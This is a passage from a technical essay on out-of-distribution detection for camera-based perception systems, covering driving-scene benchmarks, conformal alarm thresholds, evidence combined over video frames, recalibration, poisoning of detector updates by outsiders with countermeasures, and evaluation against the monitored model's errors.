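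For new objects, they used Lost and Found (photographs of real obstacles on German roads) and Cityscapes images with objects inserted by a generative model. For weather, they used artificial fog, rain and lens flare, as well as real bad weather from ACDC. The table shows the FPR95 (lower is better) for some of the stronger versions of three networks.

| Abnormal images | Grounding DINO, flow | Grounding DINO, mixture | CLIP, mixture | DINOv2, flow |
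|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road obstacles | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Inserted objects | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Light artificial fog | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Artificial lens flare | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Artificial rain | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Real fog | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Real night | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
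| Real rain | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Real snow | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Grounding DINO with a flow was the best overall, but it missed about a third of the images in light fog and real rain. The artificial rain includes drops on the lens, whereas the real "rain" images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. The detector therefore seems to detect disturbances to the camera better than wet streets. Missing wet streets may be acceptable if the monitored model works well on them.

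Keser and colleagues also tried seven scores taken from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Across the tests with real obstacles, inserted objects, heavy artificial fog, and artificial rain, six of the scores missed between 60% and 99% of the abnormal images. The seventh was GradNorm, the gradient-based score from the full-spectrum tests. Its FPR95 was 0.06 for fog and 0.00 for rain, about as good as the best pretrained features, but 0.43 for real obstacles and 0.94 for inserted objects.

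Part of this gap may be due to the segmentation network's use of ResNet-50, an older design than the one in Grounding DINO. In a fairer comparison, with ResNet-50 throughout, CLIP's broader training improved the detection of objects but made fog detection worse. With a mixture model, CLIP's ResNet-50 missed 36% of the real obstacles, while one trained only on ImageNet missed 62%. For heavy fog, CLIP's version missed 47% and the ImageNet version missed 28%.

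### Reading the benchmark critically

The figures of 0.16 and 0.02 come from the best of 95 combinations of network and density model, which Keser and colleagues selected using the same test images. A team that has to choose a combination before it sees any anomalies should expect worse results. Even switching from the larger Grounding DINO network to the smaller one raised the FPR95 for inserted objects from 0.02 to 0.20.

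It is also unclear how much the detector is responding to the objects themselves. The images of real obstacles come from a separate collection filmed on other streets, and the comparison includes no images of those streets without obstacles, so the detector may partly be reacting to an unusually empty road. Objects inserted by a generative model avoid this problem because the background is the same, but the model may leave traces around them. Redrawing an ordinary car with the same model could test whether such traces raise the anomaly score.

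The conference paper says that Cityscapes was also the reference for the tests on real weather, but a longer version of the study says that the reference was ACDC's own clear-weather images. Using ACDC's images makes a much better test, because they show the same places in clear and bad weather. With Cityscapes as the reference, a detector could do well just by recognising a different camera or country.

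Fog and night count as anomalies in this benchmark only because the reference images show fair weather by day. A system meant for night driving has to treat night scenes as normal, so its team would add night images to the reference set. A detector that still flagged 98% of night scenes would be useless. The benchmark doesn't show how well the detector would find obstacles after this change. A wider range of normal vectors could make obstacles harder to separate, as widening the definition of normal did in the full-spectrum tests.

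The results on the Indian Driving Dataset show that an image can be unlike the reference images without being too difficult for the model. With CLIP, DINOv2 or Grounding DINO features, at most 5% of the Indian street scenes passed as normal at the usual threshold. Yet a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes still partly worked on them, with a mean intersection over union of 44% (100% would be a perfect match). It did somewhat better on the Indian images most similar to Cityscapes, so the similarity score contains some information about errors. But a car that stopped at every alarm would stop almost constantly in India, even on roads where the network worked fairly well. The alarms are correct if the operational design domain is limited to German cities, but if it includes India, the team needs Indian reference images.

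### Why the best score changes with the network

An example with two features shows how the ranking of cosine similarity and ordinary distance can reverse between networks. Suppose a typical clear image has the vector (3, 4), with length 5. In one network, fog halves both features, giving (1.5, 2). The direction is unchanged, so cosine similarity stays at 1 and doesn't detect the fog, but the ordinary distance is 2.5. In another network, fog gives (4, 3). The length is unchanged, the cosine similarity falls to 0.96, and the ordinary distance is only 1.4. If clear images in the second network vary a lot in length but very little in direction, cosine similarity is the better score.

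Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found such reversals when they compared 22 scores on image classifiers. For VGG-13, an older network that they trained from scratch, scores from the classifier's output were among the best when the OOD images were similar to the normal ones. For less similar images, scores based on the geometry of the feature vectors became more competitive. For a pretrained vision transformer that they trained further on the task, the best scores often measured how much of a vector remains after removing the directions in which normal vectors vary most.

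They link this to *neural collapse*, in which training a classifier tends to pull each class's vectors towards a single point. Distances to the class centres are most informative when the classes are tight. The transformer's classes were much looser, possibly because it kept other information from its earlier training. Statistical tests confirmed that networks with similar degrees of collapse tend to have similar rankings of scores, though this doesn't prove that collapse causes the rankings.

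Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measurements of collapse to predict which scores would work on a new network. The predictions transferred well from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, a similar network. On 47 ImageNet models and on the transformers, the predictions were about as good as a random shortlist of the same length. So there is no reliable way yet to choose a score for a new kind of network without testing scores on it. The measurements also need class labels, which a collection of whole scenes may not have.

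The ranking of the networks also changes with the task. DINOv2 did poorly on Cityscapes, but in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a nearest-neighbour score on its features had an average FPR95 of 28% on ImageNet, compared with 43% for a score that compares CLIP's image features with text. CLIP did better on one of the four OOD datasets, which consists of photographs of places. For defects in manufactured products, *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) ranks DINOv3, a later network in the DINO series, first and CLIP well behind. The proposed reason is that CLIP keeps little information about individual pixels. The best network for detecting small cracks in the pad may therefore differ from the best one for detecting fog.

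Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, give a reason for optimism. They compared two detectors in 59 combinations of network and task, covering both images and text. One detector was the Mahalanobis distance, computed without class labels. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the feature vectors and computes:

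T(z) = ‖∇ log p(z)‖² / κ(z)

The numerator measures how steeply the log-density changes, and κ measures how sharply it curves. For a standard bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, T is the squared distance from the centre divided by 1,000, so it is about 1 for typical samples, 0.625 for a point at a distance of 25, and 0 at the peak. Like the typicality test for pixels, T can reveal images that are unusually close to the peak. ReSCOPED flags an image if its T is unusual compared with the values for the reference images.

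The better detector depended on the dataset with weaker networks, but both worked well and performed almost equally with the largest versions of DINOv3. This suggests that a team with a strong network can start with the simpler Mahalanobis distance. However, the comparison covered only two detectors, and the image tests used small pictures and ImageNet categories instead of driving scenes. Keser and colleagues didn't test DINOv3, so it is uncertain whether the two detectors would also perform almost equally on road obstacles.

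### Using text to describe normal scenes

CLIP and similar *vision-language models* can compare an image with written descriptions. For the landing pad, a team might write "an empty landing pad", "a person on a landing pad" and "a wet landing pad". The model computes the similarity between the image and each description, and the detector raises an alarm if every similarity is below a threshold. The team can define normal input without reference images, but still needs them to set the threshold.

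"Fits well" can mean two things, which *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) calls *level* and *sharpness*. The level is the highest similarity, and the sharpness is how far it exceeds the average. The example below uses invented similarities to the three descriptions.

| Image | Similarities | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
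| Unfamiliar scene | 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous scene | 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

A score based on the sharpness of the similarities misses unfamiliar scenes, while one based on their overall level misses ambiguous scenes. The popular MCM score turns the similarities into probabilities and takes the largest. De la Jara and colleagues prove that adding the same number to every similarity leaves MCM unchanged, so MCM does not measure their level. On photographs of bird species, MCM had an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 2% for a score based on level. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful than level. MCM performed close to chance on satellite images, which matched none of the descriptions sharply, so it may also perform poorly with downward-facing cameras.

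Each of the seven detectors tested on 17 datasets had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. Adding unrelated words for comparison lowered MCM's FPR95 by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on handwritten digits.

Their own method, the Complementary Evidence Guard, computes three values for each image: an existing score, the level and the sharpness. It then finds each value's percentile among normal images and uses the lowest, so one suspicious value is enough to raise an alarm. With MCM as the existing score, this cut the average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. It is one of the more promising methods of 2026 because it needs only unlabelled normal images for calibration. But it misses almost a third of abnormal images on average, and most of the tests use pictures of single objects.

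Some researchers apply vision-language models to whole road scenes. *Vision and Language* (2026) uses the similarity between CLIP's image and text features as a fast warning of road hazards, without first detecting individual objects. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four vision-language models as sensors that recognise elements of the ODD in road images without task-specific training. Such a model could detect fog for a conditioned detector when the nearest weather station is too far away. However, it can check only conditions listed in advance, whereas a model of the reference images can also respond to unanticipated faults.

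### Small objects in large scenes

A detector that uses one vector for the whole frame may still miss the deer. DINOv2 divides images into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a landing-pad frame has about 6,200 patches and the deer covers about four. If the detector averages the patch vectors, the deer contributes less than a thousandth of the average. Keser and colleagues' whole-frame vectors from Grounding DINO worked well for road obstacles, perhaps partly because they combine three layers with different levels of detail.

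A detector could instead score every patch and raise an alarm if any score is too high, but each normal image would then have thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. If the patches were independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of frames would require a rate of about one in 600,000 per patch. Keser and colleagues prefer whole-image scores for this reason, and they show examples in which a leading pixel-level method flags many harmless areas.

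As a compromise, *SAFe* (2026) fits flows to the feature vectors at individual image locations, then uses a separate segmentation model to group neighbouring locations into regions and combines their scores. A region covering the whole deer would get a score based on all four of its patches, while a single odd patch of concrete would count for less within its larger region. But the flows need class labels for the training images, so a team would first have to label the concrete, markings and people in its reference images.

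## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid in use

Every detector needs an alarm threshold, however it computes its anomaly score. The convention behind FPR95, which Keser and colleagues followed in their driving tests, is to set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass. This makes detectors easy to compare, but the threshold would be unusable in operation. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a 5% false-alarm rate gives 5,400 false alarms an hour. Even a 1% rate gives 1,080. To raise only one false alarm a day, the detector could flag no more than one normal frame in about 2.6 million.

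The convention doesn't ensure good detection either, because a threshold based only on normal images doesn't control the share of OOD images that are missed (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025, *ASAT*). With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, between 32% and 91% of OOD images passed as normal in a standard benchmark.

### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

Let π be the share of frames that are OOD, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate on normal frames. Bayes' rule then gives

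share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one frame in 1,000 is OOD, 100,000 frames contain 100 OOD frames. A detector that catches 90% of them raises 90 real alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also raises 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 normal frames, so under 2% of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 OOD frames would barely raise that share, so a large improvement requires fewer false alarms.

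| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 frames | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. Two decades later, most intrusion detection systems still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). In *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, Plevris (2024) applies the argument to cameras used to detect cracks in bridges and buildings, and warns that people may start to disregard a system that is usually wrong.

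The choice of detector can also depend on how rare the target images are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble whose false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. The paper recommends deriving the threshold from the user's own base rate, which is difficult at a new site, where nobody yet knows how often faults occur.

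The base rate also depends on whether the team counts frames or faults. A smear that stays on the lens for an hour produces 108,000 OOD frames, but it is one fault and needs one alarm. An operator will probably care more about false alarms per flight or per day than per frame.

### The conformal p-value

A team can set the threshold without knowing the base rate if it only wants to limit false alarms. The *conformal p-value* compares a new image's score with the scores of n calibration images:

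p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is at or below a chosen limit. With 999 calibration images and a limit of 0.01, the numerator of p(x) can be at most 10 for an alarm, so the detector flags an image when nine or fewer calibration images score at least as high.

If the new image is normal, it is the same kind of image as the 999 calibration images, so it is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 are ranked by score. Its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/1,000, or 1%, and ties can only lower this chance. The 1 added in the p-value calculation counts the new image itself. Without it, an image stranger than all of 50 calibration images would get a p-value of 0 and cause an alarm at a 1% limit, although a normal image has a 1 in 51 chance of being the strangest.

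With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 images. With fewer, the detector can never raise an alarm, however strange the image.

This guarantee holds for any score, whatever the shape of its distribution. It would hold even if the score were a random number, so it gives no information about how many faults the detector catches. It requires that the new image and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. The calibration images must also not be used to fit the model of normal input, because images used in fitting tend to get low scores, which would make the threshold too low.

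The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, so the real rate with the one set it has may be higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in detail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) shows that the real rate for a single set follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration images and ℓ is (n + 1) times the false-alarm limit, rounded down. In a check with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, the observed rates fitted the formula closely.

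| Independent calibration images | Real false-alarm rate at a 1% limit, for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A team can allow for an unlucky sample of images by using a stricter rule. If it has 999 images and flags a new one only when at most four of them score as high or higher, the same distribution gives about 97% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%. The stricter rule will also miss more faults.

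### Why consecutive frames break the guarantee

Video frames are not exchangeable with a set of calibration images from other days. If low sun gives one frame a p-value of 0.005, the next frame will probably have almost the same value. A 1% false-alarm rate may therefore mean 99 flights without a false alarm and one with a false alarm on every frame.

In the calibration set, too, the number of flights matters more than the number of frames. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) draws one random window of video from each calibration drive, which makes the calibration data independent but greatly reduces their number. With one window from each of 20 flights, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%.

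For a landing pad, it may be better to calibrate the threshold on whole flights instead of single frames, because a limit on false alarms per flight is much more useful than one per frame. The team takes the highest anomaly score from each of the 20 held-back flights and sets the threshold at the largest of these. If normal flights are exchangeable and of similar length, the chance that a new one causes any false alarm is at most 1 in 21. With 99 held-back flights, it is at most 1 in 100. The disadvantage is that the detector will miss any fault that scores lower than the strangest moment in the held-back flights.

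### Combining evidence over time

A single odd frame matters less than a run of them, so many systems wait for more frames before raising an alarm. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that frame-by-frame alarms make an otherwise accurate detector unusable, and accepts an event only after it persists over several frames. If frames were independent and 5% caused false alarms, five false alarms in a row would occur about once every 30 hours at 30 frames per second. But consecutive frames are not independent. Waiting removes brief false alarms but does little about unusual conditions that last, such as ten seconds of glare, which can produce 300 flagged frames in a row.

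Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine p-values in a more gradual way, using a *martingale*. This works like a gambler's stake in a fair game. The stake starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p:

| p-value | Factor | Stake after ten such values |
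|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 9.8 million |

For normal images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average factor is 1. If they are also independent, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. To avoid having to choose ε, Cai and Koutsoukos average the stake over all its values:

M = ∫₀¹ Π εpₖ^(ε−1) dε

They built two detectors on this statistic. One uses a variational autoencoder to produce several reconstructions of each frame, and computes a p-value from the error of each. It then adds up the evidence from successive frames:

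S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. Subtracting δ at each frame makes S fall back to zero when the evidence is weak. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, one of the paper's settings, a steady log M of 16 would raise S by 10 per frame and trigger the alarm after about 16 frames. The other detector uses a network that maps normal images close to a central point. Its anomaly score is an image's squared distance from that point, and the detector computes M over a sliding window of the last few frames.

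They tested both in a driving simulator, where a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to brake for a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. The detectors were trained on 8,160 images with little or no rain and calibrated on 2,040 more. Of 200 test runs, 92 had heavier rain than the training images. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

In every reported setting, each detector caught all 92 rainy runs and raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second. A car still travelling at 95 km/h covers 16 to 28 metres in that time.

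Zero false alarms in 108 normal runs is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The run Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 runs amount to about 13 minutes of driving, and zero false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 an hour (at 95% confidence). They also chose δ and τ by searching for settings with a short delay, apparently on the same runs. The 1-in-100 bound doesn't apply to these thresholds, because neighbouring frames are not independent. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this dependence and argue that a short window is close enough to exchangeable.

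Independent images wouldn't entirely solve the problem either, because all the p-values share one calibration set. If the scores in that set happen to be unusually low, all new p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues show this effect for Fisher's method, which also combines p-values by multiplying them. When there are three times as many new images as calibration images, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5%. A camera with 999 calibration images and 30 frames per second reaches that ratio in 100 seconds.

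#### Later versions

Kaur and colleagues' detector checks the order of frames. They alter a 16-frame window, for example by reversing or shuffling it, and a network trained on normal driving predicts which alteration they applied. The network's error is the anomaly score. They repeat this with 20 random alterations and combine the p-values with Fisher's method. Such a detector can detect a camera that has frozen on one image, which a frame-by-frame detector would miss because the image itself looks normal.

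The comparison with Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder used simulated drives in which artificial weather gradually worsened. The delay is the number of windows between the first abnormal window and the alarm, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal windows pass.

| Condition | AUROC, 2020 autoencoder | AUROC, CODiT | Delay, 2020 autoencoder | Delay, CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.52 | 0.997 | 33 | 0 |
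| Snow | 0.53 | 0.967 | Not available | 0 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.989 | 73 | 1.4 |

The method missed nothing in its own test but performed close to chance here. This fits the earlier finding that autoencoders may reconstruct foggy images easily, and is a good reason to distrust results from tests on a single kind of fault.

Kaur and colleagues prove a limit on the false-alarm rate for one window, but they assume the 20 p-values are independent. This seems doubtful, because all 20 come from the same window, and an odd but normal window may score high under every alteration. In their check with five p-values, the average false-alarm rate matched the chosen limit, but the lowest limit they tried was 5%, which is far too high for continuous video. They also note that a guarantee for a whole sequence would require a new calibration set for every input.

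*Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides by Koutsoukos, describes how he and his colleagues extended the original method by combining the two 2020 detectors. They tested the combination on real airport images, with aircraft and ground vehicles as normal input and people as the unknown class. With 5,841 calibration images, the AUROC was about 0.85, so unfamiliar objects in real images were much harder to detect than simulated rain.

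Using more frames can reduce false alarms, but not enough to make up for a weak score. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) reports fewer false alarms from accumulated evidence than from single frames. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a 3D object detector through its internal signals. At a threshold that catches 95% of the cases it looks for, going from one frame to eight lowered the false-alarm rate only from 83% to 77%.

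### Thresholds for each condition

A detector can have an acceptable average false-alarm rate and still be useless in one condition. If 10% of images are taken at night, and the false-alarm rate is 30% at night and 2.2% by day, the overall rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2%, or about 5%. At 30 frames per second, that is about 2,400 false alarms per hour by day and 32,400 per hour at night, so the night operator will soon switch the detector off.

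Computing each p-value only against calibration images from the same condition gives each condition its own false-alarm limit. A night image then raises an alarm only if it is unusual compared with other night images. This works even with a pooled or mixture model of normal input.

However, it needs far more data, because every condition requires its own calibration set. For the 20 combinations of time and weather in the landing-pad plan, limiting false alarms to 1% of flights takes at least 99 held-back flights per combination, or 1,980 in total. Accepting one false alarm in 20 flights reduces this to 19 per combination, or 380 in total, which is still a lot for a single site.

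Most teams will therefore have to merge conditions. Overcast and clear midday flights can share a threshold if their scores are similar, while night probably needs its own. If a rare condition has only three calibration flights, its smallest possible p-value is 1/4, so a detector with a 5% limit would never raise an alarm. Until the team has more flights, excluding that condition from the operational design domain (ODD) is safer than using the midday threshold.

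To bring the false-alarm rate at night from 30% down to 5%, the team has to raise the night threshold. The detector will then miss more faults, because a separate threshold doesn't improve how well the score separates faulty images from normal ones at night. If it misses too many, the team needs better reference images or different features.

### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a safe response. In the landing-pad system that Torens and colleagues describe, a software switch treats the person-finding network's output as untrustworthy whenever the ODD monitor or the OOD monitor raises an alarm. They propose disabling the automatic landing and handing control to a pilot, who always sees the camera image. Hovering and diverting are also options. Hiding the detection boxes isn't enough, because a frame without boxes looks like an empty pad. In the 2022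 flights, the monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot.

The pilot gets a warning light and two counts of images outside the limits, one for the whole flight and one for the last 30 seconds. Similar counts would help with OOD alarms. At 15 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces an average of four or five flagged frames in 30 seconds, whereas tape over the lens causes all 450 to be flagged.

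Torens and colleagues leave open whether the network may resume after the images return to normal. Without resumption, one false alarm ends its use for the flight, but allowing it to resume means the system can switch rapidly back and forth. They recommend several warning levels before the system withdraws a function completely. Using two thresholds can also prevent rapid switching. For example, the alarm could start at a p-value of 0.001 and end only after the p-value has stayed above 0.05 for ten seconds.

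The right threshold also depends on how much harm a refused image does compared with a missed error, which a team has to measure on the monitored model. Refusing an image does little harm if the aircraft only hovers for ten seconds, but much more if every aircraft has to divert. Torens and colleagues point out that repeated false detections of people could amount to a denial-of-service attack, especially at several landing sites at once. Repeated OOD alarms would have the same effect.

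### Seasons, replaced cameras and recalibration

A threshold set in October may be wrong by January, because snow, bare trees and a lower sun can raise the scores of normal images and cause more false alarms. An ageing sensor can have the same effect more slowly, and a replacement camera may change every score at once.

The p-values can reveal such changes. Over many flights, the p-values of normal images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a month in which most are below 0.3 suggests that the calibration set no longer matches current conditions.

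Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, offer a more formal test that treats each flight or drive as one data point. A network sees one new flight and one from the original collection, in random order, and guesses which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. Each correct guess multiplies a score, which starts at 1, by 1.46, and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.54. If the flights are exchangeable, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alert is at most 1%. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses, so the test suits gradual change between flights. Luo and colleagues say it isn't meant for sudden events within a flight. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a related statistic within an episode to limit the chance of any false alarm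 when monitoring a learned safety condition for a control system.

The next step depends on the change. If the model of normal input still describes the images well and only the scores have shifted slightly, a new calibration set and threshold may be enough. The first snow normally requires new reference images too. After a camera replacement, it is safest to record new flights with the new camera and recalibrate from the beginning, ideally after flying both cameras together for a while.

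Some detectors update their reference continuously. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, compare the brightness and texture of each frame with a short window of recent clean frames (12 in their main test). A frame that causes an alarm never enters this window, so the reference can't adapt to a covered lens, however long it stays covered. The system also sends only one notification per incident.

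In 9.09 hours of video without tampering, the detector raised no false alarms. This puts the true rate below about 0.33 an hour with 95% confidence, so there could still be up to about eight a day. The detector is also meant to detect only two kinds of fault: a cover that removes most of the texture and a sudden large change in brightness. On one public dataset, it caught two-thirds of these faults and under 2% of the others.

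Ma and colleagues also found that a rule against false alarms can disable a detector. Their system can ignore sudden jumps in brightness for a short time, in case someone has just switched on a light. If the threshold for starting this pause is no higher than the threshold for signalling a fault, every such fault also starts the pause, and the main alarm for sudden changes can never go off.

Adding only frames that cause no alarm to the reference doesn't protect against slow faults. Dirt that builds up over weeks may never cause an alarm, so each slightly dirtier frame enters the reference. Comparing new frames with a fixed set of checked images would reveal the change.

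### Learning from flagged images

Flagged images show which normal conditions are missing from the reference set, such as low sun on wet concrete. Adding the images of these conditions to the set should stop the false alarms.

Yamada and colleagues propose a systematic way to learn from such cases. A person labels every image that the detector flags, plus a random 20% of those that pass. Each OOD image found in this 20% sample counts five times, because four others like it probably escaped the check. The system uses these counts to estimate the share of OOD images it lets through, and sets the threshold to keep this share, with a safety margin, below 5%. It also retrains the scoring function as more OOD images arrive. An earlier method, in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), adjusts only the threshold.

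On CIFAR-10, the fixed score and the retrained score both kept the share of missed OOD images below 5% while the kind of OOD image stayed the same. When the initial score was EBO, a standard OOD score, retraining let over 40% more normal images pass by the end. After a switch to OOD images that were harder to recognise, the system missed more than 5% of them for a while. The retrained score was at first worse than the fixed one because it had specialised in the earlier kind.

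The method would need changes for a camera. At 30 frames per second, checking 20% of frames means looking at 21,600 images an hour. The system also flags everything until it has collected enough OOD examples, which happened quickly in the tests because a fifth of the images were OOD. Yamada and colleagues also assume that experts label the images, and they did not test covariate shifts such as noise.

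### How an outsider could teach the detector a false normal

The same learning step lets an outsider change the detector without touching its software. Someone who can reach the scene or the lens could repeatedly trigger alarms that look harmless, for example by putting a thin film on the glass. The operator finds nothing wrong, marks the images as normal, and a routine update adds them to the collection. Later, a real fault or a deliberate change that looks similar passes without an alarm.

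A few contaminated calibration images may be enough to make the detector miss a fault. With 999 calibration images and a 1% limit, the detector flags a new image only if at most nine calibration images score as high. Once the calibration set includes ten images taken through the filmed lens, which is a third of a second of video at 30 frames per second, the detector passes any new image that scores no higher than those ten, whether it shows the film or another fault. If the team instead calibrates with the highest score from each flight and sets the threshold at the largest of these, a single contaminated flight can have the same effect.

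An outsider who changes the images gradually can avoid alarms altogether if the detector keeps updating what it treats as normal. Suppose a detector flags anything more than 3 standard deviations from normal, and each weekly update moves its centre to the latest images. A shift of 2 standard deviations a week never triggers an alarm, but after five weeks the images are 10 standard deviations from where they started. If the centre had stayed at the original images, the detector would have raised an alarm in the second week, when the total shift reached 4 standard deviations.

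Human review of alarms is less reliable when real faults are rare. If under 2% of alarms are real, a reviewer who marks every image as normal is right over 98% of the time and may stop looking carefully. Mixing images with known faults into the review queue shows whether reviewers still notice them.

A reviewer should accept a flagged image only after naming a normal cause and confirming it from another source, such as the sun's position for glare, a weather record for fog or an inspection of the lens for a suspected smear. Tests should also show that the monitored model works under that condition. The condition should have appeared on several separate days, and no single day should supply more than a small share of the new images. An outsider can still repeat a trick for weeks, but this takes more effort and is more likely to be discovered.

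Probably the most effective check is to test the detector after every update on a locked set of known faults, such as taped lenses, smears and unfamiliar objects. If the updated detector misses a fault that the original caught, the team rejects the update or investigates. Every update should be compared with the original, because small losses can add up unnoticed when each version is compared only with the last. Keeping old versions and a record of who approved each image also lets the team undo an update if it later finds the film on the lens.

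## Testing whether the detector prevents errors

A detector with a well-chosen threshold can still prevent few errors, because the images it flags may not be the ones the monitored model gets wrong. AUROC and FPR95 don't account for the model's mistakes, so a team has to run the model and the detector on the same labelled images and check whether the detector flags the images the model gets wrong.

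### Why catching OOD images is not enough

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should be judged by how well it catches the model's errors, rather than how well it separates normal images from foreign ones. Refusing a foreign image that the model handles correctly makes the system less available without making it safer, and even a perfect OOD detector accepts the normal images that the model gets wrong.

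They add that "OOD" has no clear boundary. In their tests, one level of brightening cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures by about 13%, but the classifier still got more than 80% of them right. Whether to call those pictures OOD is a choice, but anyone with the labels can check which ones the classifier got wrong.

To measure how much this matters, they took three sets of normal images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographed house numbers) and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three showed unfamiliar objects, three had altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained images constructed to mislead the classifier. They tested each pair with two network designs, for a total of 54 combinations. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could work out what a perfect OOD detector would have done.

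The classifier had no correct answer available for unfamiliar objects, so it was wrong on every image of them that the perfect detector refused. But in most of these combinations, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the errors it missed were on normal images. In the other two groups, it missed a larger share and also refused many images that the classifier got right.

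The 7% depends on how many OOD images the test contains, and in real use the share would probably be much higher. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of normal images. In a test with 1,000 normal images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, it makes 1,050 errors, and the perfect detector misses 50 of them, or about 5%. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the classifier makes 10 errors on unfamiliar images and about 50 on normal ones for every 1,000 images. The same detector misses about 83% of those errors.

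Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the target was classifier errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which flags feature vectors outside boxes drawn around the training vectors, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. When they drew the boxes using only training images that the classifier got right, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at 68%.

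*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did relatively poorly at predicting failures. However, some scores can both detect OOD inputs and predict failures to some extent. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that maximum softmax probability (MSP), the score based on a classifier's confidence, depends strongly on whether the classifier is right.

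### What an input check still covers

The main reply to this critique is that a team can only test for errors on collected and labelled images. These won't include faults that nobody has thought of, such as condensation inside a new type of lens housing, but a detector that learns only from normal images may still flag them. Dario and colleagues describe this as a precautionary principle, under which the detector rejects abnormal images whether or not the model would have handled them correctly.

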